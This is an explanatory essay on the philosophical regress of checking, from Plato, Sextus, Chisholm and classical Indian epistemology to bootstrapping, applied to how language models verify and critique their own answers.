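# Self-verification and self-critique in language models and the regress of checking

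## What is the regress of checking?

The regress of checking is the endless series of checks that follows if every check needs a further check before anyone can rely on it. Suppose a person adds up a bill, doubts the total and adds it up again. The second sum settles the doubt only if it is right, and the person has much the same grounds for doubting it as for doubting the first. Philosophers have argued since antiquity over whether this regress is a real obstacle to knowledge or a mistake about what knowledge requires. The question now also matters in practice, because developers routinely have language models review their own output, and those reviews can also be wrong.

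### Plato's aviary

An early version of the puzzle appears in Plato's *Theaetetus*, a dialogue about what knowledge is, written around 369 BC. Socrates and the young mathematician Theaetetus are testing the proposal that knowledge is true opinion, but they can't explain how anyone can hold a false opinion. Mistakes in arithmetic are especially hard for them. Theaetetus admits that many people think five and seven make eleven. Such a person knows both the number eleven and the number twelve, so it is unclear how he could mistake one for the other.

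Socrates tries to distinguish possessing knowledge from having it. A man who owns a cloak but isn't wearing it possesses the cloak without having it on him. A man who keeps wild birds in an aviary likewise possesses all of them, but has in his hand only the one he catches. The birds represent pieces of knowledge. Someone who makes a mistake in arithmetic reaches for twelve while the birds are flying about and catches eleven, as the man might catch a ringdove when he wanted a pigeon.

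This does not satisfy Socrates for long, because it means that a piece of knowledge makes the man ignorant. Theaetetus suggests that pieces of ignorance may fly among the pieces of knowledge, and that the man who errs has caught one of those. Socrates replies that the man will think he has caught knowledge. To tell the birds apart, he would need to know which are which, and he would presumably keep that knowledge in a second aviary, where he could catch the wrong bird again. Socrates talks of "other ridiculous aviaries" and of going round in the same circle for ever, and Theaetetus has no answer.

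Plato's own question, how false opinion is possible, is narrower than the regress of checking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato on Knowledge in the Theaetetus* argues that the aviary fails to answer it. Suppose the man who thinks that 5 + 7 = 11 decides which bird to catch. If he tries to catch twelve and catches eleven, he has confused two things he knows, which is the confusion that needed explaining. If he tries to catch eleven, he must already believe that the sum is eleven, so the explanation assumes the false belief it was meant to explain. On this reading, the solution is to allow that people can think of one number under several descriptions, such as "twelve" and "the sum of five and seven". That may well repair the theory of false opinion, but the man still cannot tell which number he has caught.

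### The argument in steps

His predicament turns into a general argument with four premises:

1. Every thinker makes some false judgements, and a false judgement seems true to the thinker who makes it.
2. A thinker may therefore rely on a judgement only after a check has passed it.
3. The verdict of a check is itself a judgement, and can be false.
4. Nobody can complete an endless series of checks.

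By premises 2 and 3, each check needs another. By premise 4, nobody ever finishes, so nobody may rely on any judgement at all.

Premise 1 is Socrates' remark about the man who catches ignorance. Premise 3 seems true of people and language models, though some mechanical procedures may be exempt. The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which has a gap at the word "therefore". A thinker's mistakes may well feel like his successes, but it doesn't follow that he must check everything before he relies on it. Many philosophical replies start from that gap.

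If the argument does get going, the series can run in only three ways, which Sextus Empiricus set out for proofs in *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*. Sextus was a sceptic who probably lived in the second or third century CE, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus* (2014), and his school answered every argument with an equal and opposite one. When someone is asked to prove a claim, and then to prove the proof, the demands may go on for ever, which leaves the argument with no starting point. They may lead back to the original claim, so that claim and proof each depend on the other. Or the person may stop at something he simply assumes. Sextus has most to say against this third option. He argues that someone who assumes the opposite deserves just as much credence, and that if a bare assumption is good enough, the person might as well have assumed the original claim.

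Sextus applies the same argument to whole faculties. If the senses disagree and we use another sense impression to decide between them, that impression needs confirming too. We could use thought instead, but people also dispute the findings of thought, and using the senses to confirm those findings would be circular. He advises suspending judgement.

Aristotle had described the same three options in *Posterior Analytics* some five hundred years earlier. He reports that one party thought demonstration was the only route to understanding and concluded that nobody understands anything, because nobody can go through infinitely many demonstrations. Another party accepted circular demonstration. Aristotle rejects the circle because a demonstration must start from what is prior and more familiar, and one thing cannot be both prior and posterior to another. He chooses to stop, holding that people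 grasp some starting points without demonstrating them. He and Sextus therefore disagree about whether a stopping point can ever be better than an arbitrary assumption, and the same question arises whenever an engineer decides that one more round of review is enough.

### When an endless series does harm

A regress is not objectionable just because it is endless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* compares the natural numbers, each of which has a successor, with a series of events, each caused by an earlier one. The two series have the same structure, but people object only to the second, because there is good physical evidence that past time is finite. Whether a regress is harmful depends on what it is a regress of and what purpose it was meant to serve.

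The standard example of a harmful regress involves borrowed sugar. Anne borrows a bag of sugar from Breanna, who borrowed it from Craig, who borrowed it from Devi. If the chain ends, the sugar came from the last lender, who is now missing a bag. If it never ends, Anne has a bag that nobody is missing, because every lender relied on another lender to supply it. The philosopher Ricki Bliss, writing about chains of things that depend on one another for their existence, holds that each link in such a chain still has an explanation, and that only the existence of anything in the chain at all is unexplained. This offers little reassurance to someone who doubts checking, because they are asking the equivalent of whether there is any sugar in the chain.

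A distinction from another philosopher, Bob Hale, is more useful. Hale asks whether each member of a series must already have the feature in question in order to confer it on the one before. Where it must, he calls the explanation transmissive. Anne's sugar is transmissive, because Breanna cannot lend what she has not got. Is checking like that? If a check can lend support to a judgement only after receiving support from a check above it, the regress is as bad as Sextus thought. But perhaps a check supports a judgement simply because the check is accurate. A smoke alarm with a good sensor wakes the household even if nobody has ever tested it. Testing the alarm would give the household something extra, namely grounds for confidence in it, and they could go on to test the tester for as long as they cared to. The alarm does not wait for the result. On this second view a further check is always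 possible and never compulsory, and the regress is harmless. (Peter Klein defends endless chains of reasons along similar lines.)

### Being right and being able to tell

The smoke alarm example also shows how easily we confuse being right, being reliably right and being able to tell that we are right.

A single judgement can be right by luck. Shortly after the aviary passage in Plato's Theaetetus, Socrates describes jurors who hear about a robbery that only an eyewitness could really know about. A skilled speaker persuades them in the short time the court allows, and their verdict happens to be correct. Socrates says they reached it without knowledge.

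Reliability is a property of a source across many judgements. A pocket calculator is reliable at sums, and it doesn't need a view on its own accuracy to be reliable.

Being able to tell whether answers are right means being able to sort the right ones from the wrong ones. For example, Alice and Ben each take a test of 100 questions. Alice gets 95 right and is equally sure of all 100. Ben gets only 50 right, but he puts a cross beside exactly the 50 that are wrong. Alice is much more reliable, but only Ben can tell which of his answers are right. Ben is therefore more useful to someone who can leave questions blank but would be ruined by a single wrong answer.

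The regress bears most directly on the ability to tell whether one is right. Showing that someone lacks this ability does not show that he is wrong, or even unreliable. Sceptical arguments sometimes rely on confusing being right or reliable with being able to tell whether one is right, and so do casual statements that a language model "knows" something.

### Generators and verifiers

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to sequences of words. It generates text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, and each choice depends on the prompt and the tokens already produced, as lecture slides from Bryn Mawr College (2025) describe. The choice is usually a random draw from the likely candidates (Vassar College, *Large Language Models*, 2025), so two runs on the same question can give different answers. Because a question and its answer are also text, a user can give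 both to a model and ask whether the answer is correct, and the model will produce a verdict even if it generated the answer itself.

Researchers call a model the generator when it produces an answer, and they call whatever accepts or rejects that answer the verifier. The verifier may be the same model, another model, a program or a person. In self-verification, a model judges whether its own answer is correct. In the experiments in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), for example, the verifier received a problem and a proposed answer, wrote out some reasoning and finished with "correct" or "incorrect".

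Self-critique is a model's account of what is wrong with its own answer. A model can reach the right verdict but give the wrong critique, for example by rejecting an incorrect answer but blaming a step that was correct.

Intrinsic self-correction goes further and replaces the answer. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) defined it as a model revising its own answer without outside information. They needed the definition because some earlier experiments had used the known correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, which is impossible when the answer is unknown. They also asked why a model that can correct itself doesn't give the correct answer to begin with.

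The procedure varies. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) used two steps on some tasks, answer and then revise, and added a written critique between them on others. In some runs in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026), the model was asked only for KEEP or CHANGE. Every version has four possible outcomes, which Zhang counts separately: a right answer stays right, a right answer turns wrong, a wrong answer turns right, or a wrong answer stays wrong. A model that replaces its answer has in effect rejected the old one, so even a procedure with no explicit verdict includes an implicit verification step.

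Three quantities describe how good a verifier is:

- True acceptance rate = the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts.
- False acceptance rate = the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts.
- Precision = the share of accepted answers that are correct.

The two acceptance rates measure how often a verifier accepts correct answers and how often it accepts wrong ones. Users care about precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct. Suppose 60 of a generator's 100 answers are correct, and a verifier accepts 54 of the correct ones and 20 of the 40 wrong ones. Its true acceptance rate is 90%, its false acceptance rate is 50%, and its precision is 54 out of 74, or about 73%. Lu and colleagues subtract the generator's accuracy from the precision and call the difference verifier gain, here 13 percentage points. Verifier gain matters when the generator keeps producing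 answers until the verifier accepts one, which is a common way of using verifiers. Given unlimited attempts, the accuracy of that combination approaches the verifier's precision.

Alice, for comparison, accepts all her own answers, so her true and false acceptance rates are both 100% and her verifier gain is zero.

### A wrong sum, approved

Suppose a model is asked how many apples Jane has if she starts with 5 and picks 8 more, and it answers that 5 + 8 = 16, so Jane has 16 apples. The user asks the same model whether this is correct, and it replies "correct". The check has missed the mistake because generator and verifier both made it, which is called a shared error. The user can then ask whether the approval was right, but that reply comes from the same model, and whatever let the wrong sum through once may let it through again, so the second check needs checking too.

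*The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) tested something close to this by giving four small models short texts about sums like Jane's. The researchers planted the errors, so the models were not judging their own answers. Each case paired a faulty text with a sound one, and a model had to classify both correctly. When the wrong number appeared in only one place, as in a text with 5 + 8 = 16 that ended with 13 apples, the models got between about 60% and 99% of the pairs right. When the wrong number appeared in both places, so that the text was consistent, all four models did badly, and the weakest got only about 12% right.

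Yet all four models produced the right sum every time when asked to complete the equation. When asked to judge it, they relied on comparing the two numbers in the text and did not redo the addition.

These models are tiny by the standards of late 2026, so the 12% is no guide to how a current large model handles single digits, but the way the check failed does carry over. In Plato's terms, the models possessed the thirteen but did not have it in hand when they needed it. The ability to answer a question therefore does not guarantee the ability to check an answer to it, even when checking requires only answering again. Some wrong approvals can also be fixed without teaching the model any new facts, because redoing the sum is a different procedure from comparing two numbers on a page, and a second check that uses a different procedure may catch what the first one missed.

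## Does knowing something require a further check?

A person who checks a judgement has to use some method, and the method may be a bad one. To test it, he needs judgements that he already knows to be right or wrong. If he can sort those without the method, it is unclear why he needs it, and if he can't, it is unclear how he knows that he sorted them correctly. Philosophers call this the problem of the criterion. In one way it is worse than the regress of checking, because it could prevent him from making even the first check.

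### The problem of the criterion

Sextus Empiricus sets out the problem of the criterion in Book 2 of *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, as part of a dispute between the Stoics and the sceptics of Plato's Academy. People disagree about whether there is a criterion of truth, a standard for telling true appearances from false ones. They need an agreed criterion to settle the disagreement, but they can't agree on one until they have settled it. The ancients called this "the wheel", according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion*, which gives the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm most of the credit for the attention the problem gets today.

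Chisholm asked what we know and how we are to decide whether we know. Answering either question seems to require answering the other first. He illustrated this with Descartes' barrel of apples, as Hauptli recounts in *Supplement to Hauptli's Lectures on Chisholm's "The Problem of the Criterion"*. To throw out the bad apples, a person must know what a bad apple looks like, which he would normally learn from apples that somebody had already sorted. In *The Problem of the Criterion* (1982), Chisholm wrote that he was tempted to say nobody has begun to philosophise until he has faced this problem and seen how unappealing all the solutions are.

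Chisholm thought there were only three responses to the problem of the criterion. Particularists start with particular things they take themselves to know, such as that they have hands, and work out a criterion of knowledge from those. The drawback is that they can't support their starting judgements, because giving a reason for them would mean starting from that reason instead.

Methodists start with a criterion, such as the empiricist one that all knowledge of the world must come through the senses, and count as knowledge whatever meets it. Chisholm objected that such a criterion is sweeping and arbitrary, because methodists adopt it before they have any cases to test it on. He also thought the empiricist criterion would rule out much of what people ordinarily know.

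Sceptics conclude that nobody can answer either question. This conclusion also rests on assumptions, namely that neither question has an answer independent of the other, and that questions which depend on each other in this way have no answers. The sceptic can't support these assumptions any better than the particularist can support his belief that he has hands.

Chisholm chose particularism, in a common-sense version that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Roderick M. Chisholm* traces to the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid. His main argument was that we do know many things. Robert Amico rightly objected that this only restates the assumption. Chisholm largely agreed. He held that the problem has no solution and that every reply begs the question, but he thought particularism was the best of the unsatisfactory options because it at least lets people start working out what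 knowledge is.

Amico argued that the problem dissolves once we see that no answer could satisfy the sceptic, because we can then stop looking for one, much as we stop trying to square the circle. Sharon Ryan replied that this concedes that the sceptic is correct. Andrew Cling added that the problem would exist even if no sceptic had ever lived, because people who reject scepticism hold several beliefs about knowledge that are each plausible but can't all be true.

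### Four theories of where to stop

Philosophers have four main theories of where to stop the regress. This is a different question from the problem of the criterion, which is about where to begin.

Foundationalists hold that some judgements, such as "I have a headache", need no support from other judgements. Laurence BonJour asked what separates such a judgement from a lucky guess. Presumably it has some feature that makes it likely to be true. If the thinker has reason to believe that judgements with this feature are usually true, then the judgement depends on that reason and is not a foundation. If the thinker has no such reason, the judgement is a guess as far as the thinker can tell. William Alston replied that this argument confuses having a justified belief with showing that the belief is justified. On his view, the feature can justify my belief that I have a headache even if I haven't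 noticed the feature.

Coherentists hold that judgements support one another, like the answers in a crossword. But a well-plotted novel is also coherent, and that doesn't make it true. BonJour, a coherentist who later became a foundationalist, replied that a thinker's system of beliefs must also take in involuntary observations. If the system stays coherent for years as it takes them in, it probably describes the world accurately. This is a good reply, but it seems to give observations some support that doesn't come from coherence, which is close to the foundationalist view.

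Coherentism is another way to avoid Chisholm's three options. The thinker starts with beliefs about particular cases and beliefs about criteria, and adjusts both until they fit. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the thinker still relies on beliefs that the sceptic disputes. Earl Conee therefore starts from how things seem to the thinker, without assuming that any of it is true, and accepts that the adjustment might end in scepticism. The drawback is that the thinker may use the method of adjustment to conclude that the method is good, and philosophers disagree about whether an argument in which a source supports itself has any value.

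Infinitists accept an endless chain of reasons. Peter Klein, the best-known infinitist, requires only that a further reason be available when somebody asks for it, in the way that a person who can add is ready for sums he has never seen. This answers the objection that nobody can think infinitely many thoughts. The harder objection is that if each reason only passes on the support it got from the next, none of them has any support to pass on. Klein answers that justification grows as the thinker supplies more reasons, rather than passing from one reason to another. Since the thinker never reaches the end of the chain, his justification is always provisional.

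Externalists hold that a thinker knows something if a reliable process produced his true belief, whether or not he can show that the process is reliable. They therefore reject the weak premise in the regress argument, that a thinker may rely on a judgement only after it has passed a check.

BonJour's objection uses the example of Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence for or against clairvoyance, or for thinking that he has the power. One day he finds himself believing that the President is in New York, and he is right. Most people feel that Norman doesn't know this, because from his point of view the belief came out of nowhere. Alvin Goldman, a leading externalist, replied that Norman ought to distrust the belief, since people don't generally have such powers, and that a belief the thinker ought to distrust is not knowledge even if its source is reliable. This reply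 explains how we would react to a real Norman, but it works less well for BonJour's, who by stipulation has no evidence either way. An externalist can still insist that BonJour's Norman knows where the President is but doesn't realize that he knows.

### Animal and reflective knowledge

Ernest Sosa's theory accommodates both reactions to Norman. He calls a true belief from a sufficiently reliable faculty "animal knowledge". "Reflective knowledge" also requires a view of one's own beliefs that explains how they come to be knowledge.

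A birdwatcher might be able to tell two species of warbler apart at a glance, and almost always be right, without knowing how she does it. When she recognises the bird in the hedge as a willow warbler, she has animal knowledge that it is one. Later she works out that she has been responding to the colour of the legs, and sees from her notebooks how rarely she is wrong. She now also has reflective knowledge, which on Sosa's view strengthens her original animal knowledge but was not required for it.

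The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Sosa's approach doesn't escape the wheel, because he begins with things people know, and the sceptic denies that anyone is entitled to begin there. But Sosa's birdwatcher is better placed than Chisholm's particularist in one respect, because her first judgements are not bare assumptions. If her eyes are good, she already meets the right criterion for knowledge, even though she can't state it. The weakness is that this depends on her eyes being good. If they were bad, she would have built up her picture of herself with the same bad eyes, and it might have looked just as satisfactory to her.

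### Knowing that one knows

Animal knowledge without reflective knowledge is possible only if a person can know something without knowing that she knows it. Some philosophers rule this out by accepting the KK principle, which holds that anyone who knows something also knows that she knows it. A weaker version, which Keating discusses in *Kumārila Bhaṭṭa and Pārthasārathi Miśra on First- and Higher-Order Knowing*, requires only that she be in a position to know that she knows, without further inquiry into the world.

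The principle that whoever knows something also knows that she knows it has some appeal. It would be odd to say that it is raining and then add that you have no idea whether you know this. But if the principle is true, she must also know that she knows that she knows it, and so on without end. This is harmless if the further knowledge comes automatically with the first, but if each level requires a separate check, nobody can complete them all and so nobody knows anything.

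Timothy Williamson's argument against KK, in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), concerns a man looking at a distant tree. The tree is 666 inches tall, and the man can't judge its height to the nearest inch. The argument runs as follows:

1. The man knows the limits of his eyesight. For every number *i*, he knows that if the tree is *i* + 1 inches tall, he does not know that it isn't *i* inches tall.
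2. He knows that the tree is not 0 inches tall.
3. By the KK principle, he knows that he knows this.
4. From steps 1 and 3 he can deduce that the tree is not 1 inch tall. If it were, he wouldn't know that it isn't 0 inches tall, and he does know that. So he now knows that it is not 1 inch tall.
5. The same reasoning takes him from 1 inch to 2 inches, and after 666 rounds he knows that the tree is not 666 inches tall.

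But the tree is 666 inches tall, and nobody can know a falsehood. Williamson concludes that KK is the false assumption. Without KK, the man can't use "I know that it isn't 0 inches tall" as a premise, so he can't begin the deduction.

Defenders of KK, such as Robert Stalnaker, reject step 1 instead. Suppose that a gauge is accurate to within 50 inches whenever it is working normally, and that it reads 716. Its user then knows that the height is at least 666 inches. If the height is exactly 666, he knows that it isn't 665, even though the difference is only an inch. So knowledge does not always require the margin that step 1 assumes. Anyone who gives this reply must count the user as knowing even when the gauge is off by the full 50 inches, which Williamson would call luck. The dispute is still open, but neither side thinks that ordinary knowledge requires an infinite series of investigations.

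### The Indian debate

Philosophers in India argued about almost exactly this question for more than a thousand years. Their term for a source of knowledge, such as perception, inference or testimony, is *pramāṇa*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology in Classical Indian Philosophy* (2011) reports that the Buddhist Nāgārjuna raised the regress as an objection to such sources in the second century. The Indian debate recognised the same three outcomes that Sextus, probably writing within a century or so of Nāgārjuna, described for proofs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, some Indian philosophers added a fourth, that a source might establish itself as well as its object, as a lamp lights itself along with the room.

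The most influential answer came from Kumārila Bhaṭṭa, a seventh-century philosopher of Mīmāṃsā, a school devoted to interpreting the Vedas, the oldest Hindu scriptures. Kumārila held that a cognition, a particular event of perceiving or judging, has intrinsic authority. We are entitled to accept it without checking it first, and we give it up only if something defeats it.

Kumārila argues for this with a regress. If a cognition counted for nothing until another confirmed it, the second would need a third, and no cognition would ever be confirmed. He says that if the capacity to justify is not there already, nothing else can supply it. His commentators said that on the opposing view "the whole world would be blind" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kumārila*). The regress would stop if some later cognition could stand without confirmation. The Mīmāṃsā reply is that if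 the confirming cognition can be valid without proof, so can the one it confirms. This reply appears in Shantarakshita and Kamalashila's *Tattvasangraha*, an eighth-century Buddhist work that sets out the opposing case before attacking it. Another verse there says of validity without proof that "it is far better to admit it at the very first step" (Kamlashila and Jha's edition).

Kumārila accepts that people are sometimes wrong. A man sees something shiny on the beach, takes it for silver, picks it up and finds that it is mother-of-pearl. The later cognition contradicts the earlier one and defeats it. Defeat can also be indirect. In an example that Keating takes from the eleventh-century commentator Pārthasārathi, a man sees a shell as yellow, then learns that he has an eye disease and concludes that the yellow comes from the disease.

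Mīmāṃsā holds that the defeating cognition needs no further check, and the *Tattvasangraha* also preserves its argument. There would be a regress if one cognition's invalidity depended on another's invalidity, but it depends on the validity of the defeating cognition, and validity needs no outside support. The man accepts that he is holding mother-of-pearl on the same terms on which he first accepted that he saw silver. If another cognition defeats the second one, his first belief is restored. Kumārila says that people look no further after three or four cognitions. McCrea (2018), in *Justification, Credibility and Truth*, takes this as a rule of thumb, since a new defeater could always turn up. Kumārila adds that nobody should suspect a defect without a specific reason.

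Kumārila's commentators disagreed about the status of the cognition that the man on the beach has before he picks the thing up. Pārthasārathi held that it was false from the start and only seemed true, though the man was entitled to trust it. Sucaritamiśra held that it really was valid until something defeated it, because being valid is nothing more than producing a definite conviction. McCrea thinks Sucaritamiśra is closer to what Kumārila wrote. If so, Kumārila's view has a serious drawback. The man who has inspected his find four times has the same kind of justification as the man who has glanced at it once, and can't claim to be any closer to the truth.

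Nyāya, the school of logic, disagreed. Its members accepted that people normally take a cognition to be true without thinking about it, but held that people need some further means to find out whether it is true. Gaṅgeśa, writing in the fourteenth century, argued that if a true perception were enough to show its own truth, nobody could doubt it, yet people sometimes doubt accurate perceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gaṅgeśa* (2020) also gives the example of a thirsty man who sees water, isn't sure of it, walks over and drinks. He settles the doubt by reasoning that he wouldn't be drinking now if the perception had been mistaken.

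Kumārila objected to this kind of test. Buddhists in the tradition of Dharmakīrti had said that we can be sure of a jar only when it does what jars do, such as carry water. But noticing that the jar is carrying water is another cognition, and Kumārila saw no reason to trust it more than the sight of the jar. He held that failure to hold water would be a good reason to doubt that first sight, but that success adds no new kind of justification.

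The Nyāya philosophers had several answers:

- Vātsyāyana, around 400 CE, appealed to practice. People do certify some of what they know, by noticing for example that they have it from perception, and they do so without certifying the certificate. If that led to a regress, everyday life would have come to a halt, and it hasn't.
- Uddyotakara, around 600, faced a chicken-and-egg version of the problem: an action succeeds only if the cognition behind it is valid, and only success shows that the cognition is valid. He replied that the cycle of rebirth has no beginning, so even a newborn baby acts on cognitions that earlier lives have tested. Shida (2004), in *The Theory of Truth in the Classical Nyāya System*, points out that those earlier lives must have included plenty of failures too.
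- Jayanta, in the ninth century, let people act first. A man can walk towards water while doubting that it is there, and he learns the truth when he arrives. There the testing ends, because nobody who is succeeding at something doubts that he is.
- Vācaspati, in the tenth, allowed for experience. Once people have repeatedly tested cognitions of a certain kind, they can infer that a new one of that kind is true before they act on it.

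Jayanta's answer is the crucial one, but Mīmāṃsā philosophers objected that people also succeed at things in dreams. According to Shah's *Indian Logic Part 02*, Jayanta replied that a man who is awake has no doubt that he is awake. His opponents then asked why, in that case, he didn't examine the original cognition instead of the success. Shah reports Jayanta's answer that people don't do this, but act straight away and see what happens.

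Kumārila seems to have the stronger position on the regress. Jayanta stops the series at a cognition that needs no test, and according to Shida's 2002 article, Vācaspati does the same for several of the cognitions that testing relies on. Gaṅgeśa says openly that even when we are certifying something, we presume our cognitions true unless there is a defeater, which is Kumārila's rule applied to the check itself. So both schools accept some cognitions without checking them, but they disagree about how early in the series to do so.

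Nyāya also has the stronger position on claims that can't be tested. Kumārila's rule protects a thinker only where mistakes tend to come to light, and they can't in the case he cared about most. The Vedas promise heaven to those who perform certain sacrifices. Nobody can observe whether the promise is kept, and on his view the Vedas have no author who might have lied or been misinformed. Nothing could ever defeat the promise, so under his rule he must go on accepting it. Jayanta also accepted the Vedas, but he saw that it was not enough that nobody had refuted them. He said a wise man must establish the text's authority before starting a ritual that is very expensive and has no visible result. He proposed to do this by showing that the text's source was trustworthy, much as one might for a medical text by trying its cures.

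The two schools may have been closer on KK than their slogans suggest. Nyāya rejects it because knowing that one knows takes a separate act of looking back at the cognition. Mīmāṃsā's talk of self-certifying knowledge sounds like an endorsement, and Daniel Immerman has argued that Kumārila would accept the weaker version, on which a woman who sees her cat on the couch already has all she needs to know that she knows it is there. Keating disagrees. Kumārila would have given her belief the same initial standing if she had mistaken a lumpy pillow for the cat, so that standing can't amount to knowledge that she knows. Kumārila also denies that a cognition can have itself as its object. To learn that she has seen the cat, she must reason back from something else, such as her memory of it, and that is a new cognition from a different source. If Keating is right, Kumārila thought that one can know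 something without a further check but needs one to know that one knows it.

### What a thinker lacks if he stops

Scepticism is the only position here that never lets the thinker stop checking. The others all let him rely on some judgement he has not checked, though he has to give something up in each case.

| Position | Where the thinker may stop | What he then lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Particularism | At particular things he takes himself to know | Any reason for them beyond the assumption that he knows them |
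| Methodism | At his criterion | Any reason to prefer it to another criterion |
| Foundationalism | At a basic judgement | An argument for that judgement |
| Coherentism | When his judgements fit together | Support from outside the system |
| Infinitism | Wherever nobody is asking for a further reason | A final justification, since his is always provisional |
| Externalism | At any judgement from a reliable process | Possibly any way of telling that the process is reliable |
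| Sosa's view | At animal knowledge | Reflective knowledge, meaning an understanding of why his belief is knowledge |
| Mīmāṃsā | At the first cognition, if nothing defeats it | A guarantee of truth and, on Keating's reading, knowledge that he knows |
| Nyāya | At the first cognition for most everyday purposes, or at successful action if he is in doubt | Certification, until he has acted or identified the source |

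## Can a source of belief vouch for its own reliability?

Most positions that let a thinker stop checking allow him to rely on a source of belief, such as his eyesight, before he has shown that it is reliable. If he tries to show this afterwards, he will probably have to use his eyesight to do it. Thomas Reid thought such attempts were hopeless. He wrote that using reasoning to prove that we can trust reasoning is as absurd as settling doubts about a man's honesty by asking him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains that the man would claim to be honest whether he was or not.

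The American philosopher William Alston called this epistemic circularity, which means relying on a source of belief to show that the same source is reliable. He agreed that it is hard to avoid, but thought it was a much less serious problem than Reid supposed.

### Checking the senses with the senses

Suppose you see a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, and I look too, to check whether you are right. If I do this for a large sample of beliefs people formed by looking and listening, and 97% turn out to be true, I seem to have good evidence that the senses are reliable. But I used my own senses to collect it. Alston (1986) points out in *Epistemic Circularity* that a camera wouldn't help, because somebody has to look at the photographs. Arguing that the senses must be reliable because they let us predict what will happen wouldn't help either, since we find out whether a prediction came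 true by looking.

Alston calls a source "basic" if every otherwise good argument for its reliability uses premises from that source. He finds it plausible that perception, memory, introspection and reasoning are all basic, though he doesn't claim to have proved it.

The goldfinch argument assumes its conclusion only in practice, because I trust my eyes while I collect the premises. A logically circular argument includes its conclusion among its premises, but here the premises are about birds and the conclusion is about the senses. For Alston, whether this practical circularity ruins the argument depends on what makes me justified in believing the premises. If I must first be justified in believing that my senses are reliable, the argument is no use, because I already need the justification it is meant to provide. But perhaps I am justified in believing that there is a goldfinch simply because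 I seem to see one and have no good reason to think otherwise. In that case I can collect my premises without any view about my senses, and end with a justified belief that they are reliable, which I lacked at the start.

Alston supports the more lenient requirement with much the same regress argument that Kumārila's followers used to defend the first cognition. If seeming to see a goldfinch needs the backing of a justified belief about reliability, then the experience and the belief together presumably need backing too, and so on, so we may as well accept the experience without further backing.

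Even on the lenient view, the argument can't persuade anyone who truly distrusts his senses, because he would reject the premises. It may help someone who relies on his senses but wonders whether he has any good reason to. It also fails for anyone who insists on justifying each premise as he goes. To show that his belief about the goldfinch is justified, he needs the principle that beliefs formed by looking are justified. To defend that principle, he needs the claim that looking is reliable, which is what he set out to prove, so the argument is logically circular after all. Alston concluded that nobody can give any belief what he called "full reflective justification", because although we can support any belief we choose, we can't also support everything which that support relies on.

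This account is sensible for the senses, but it is too permissive about other sources. Alston saw the problem himself, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his later remark that a crystal-ball gazer could make the same argument. If gazing happens to be reliable, its record, as judged by gazing, can show that it is. But people usually ask about reliability to separate good sources from bad ones, and a believer in either kind could make this argument with equal confidence.

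### Roxanne's fuel gauge

In 2000 the philosopher Jonathan Vogel published an example that has dominated the discussion since. Roxanne's car has an accurate fuel gauge, but she has no evidence about whether it is accurate and no other way of telling how much fuel she has. One morning she looks at the gauge and reasons as follows:

1. The gauge reads "full".
2. The tank is full.
3. So the gauge is right on this occasion.

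The next day it reads "¼", and she reasons the same way. After ten days she notes that the gauge has a perfect record and concludes that it is reliable.

Vogel called this bootstrapping and used it against reliabilism, the externalist view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Roxanne's eyes and the gauge are both reliable. If deduction and induction are reliable too, then on this view every belief in the chain is justified, including her final belief that the gauge is reliable. Yet almost everyone agrees that she has learned nothing about whether the gauge is reliable.

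The procedure fails as a test of the gauge at step 3. Testing a gauge requires comparing its reading with something that could differ from it, such as a dipstick measurement. Roxanne compares the reading with her own belief about the tank, which she took from the reading. The two would have matched even if the tank had been empty and the needle stuck at "full". Because her procedure could not have found a mismatch, the match is no evidence that the gauge is reliable.

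The final induction from ten days to a general conclusion is not the main problem. In *Tell Me You Love Me*, Titelbaum imagines that Roxanne already knows the gauge is either always right or always wrong. She could then bootstrap her way to the conclusion from a single reading, without induction.

Alston's survey of the senses is also circular, but it is better than Roxanne's in that it can find errors. When I go to the window to look for your goldfinch, I may see a sparrow. His imaginary success rate was 97%, so some of the beliefs failed, whereas Roxanne will get 100% even if her gauge is unreliable.

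Ludwig Wittgenstein describes a similar case in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953, section 265). A man isn't sure that he has remembered the departure time of a train, so he calls to mind how the page of the timetable looked. Wittgenstein objects that this confirms nothing unless the remembered page is itself correct. He compares the man to someone who buys several copies of the morning paper to check that what it says is true. All the copies come from one press, so they would agree whether or not the story was true. The example is part of Wittgenstein's attack on the idea of a language that only its speaker could understand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* warns that every reading of that attack is controversial, but the newspaper example doesn't depend on the attack. The traveller's check is slightly better than buying a second copy, because his picture of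 the page might have contradicted his first memory of the time.

### Is the circle to blame?

Stewart Cohen thinks the fault lies in any theory that lets a source give someone knowledge before she knows the source is reliable. Such a theory makes knowledge "too easy", because she can use what she learned from the source to conclude that the source is reliable. Reliabilism is one example, but a theory on which knowledge depends on evidence has the same problem if it lets a person use her evidence without knowing that it is a good guide to the truth.

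Cohen and James Van Cleve also make this objection to Sosa's reflective knowledge. The birdwatcher could use her eyesight to establish a track record for her eyesight, and her beliefs would then cohere well enough to count as reflective knowledge. On Sosa's view, the second stage would require almost nothing of her beyond what Roxanne did.

Requiring her to know that the source is reliable before she learns anything from it would block bootstrapping, but it leads back to the problem of the criterion, and then to scepticism. Van Cleve argued that every theory that blocks bootstrapping will have this trouble, so we must choose between easy knowledge and no knowledge.

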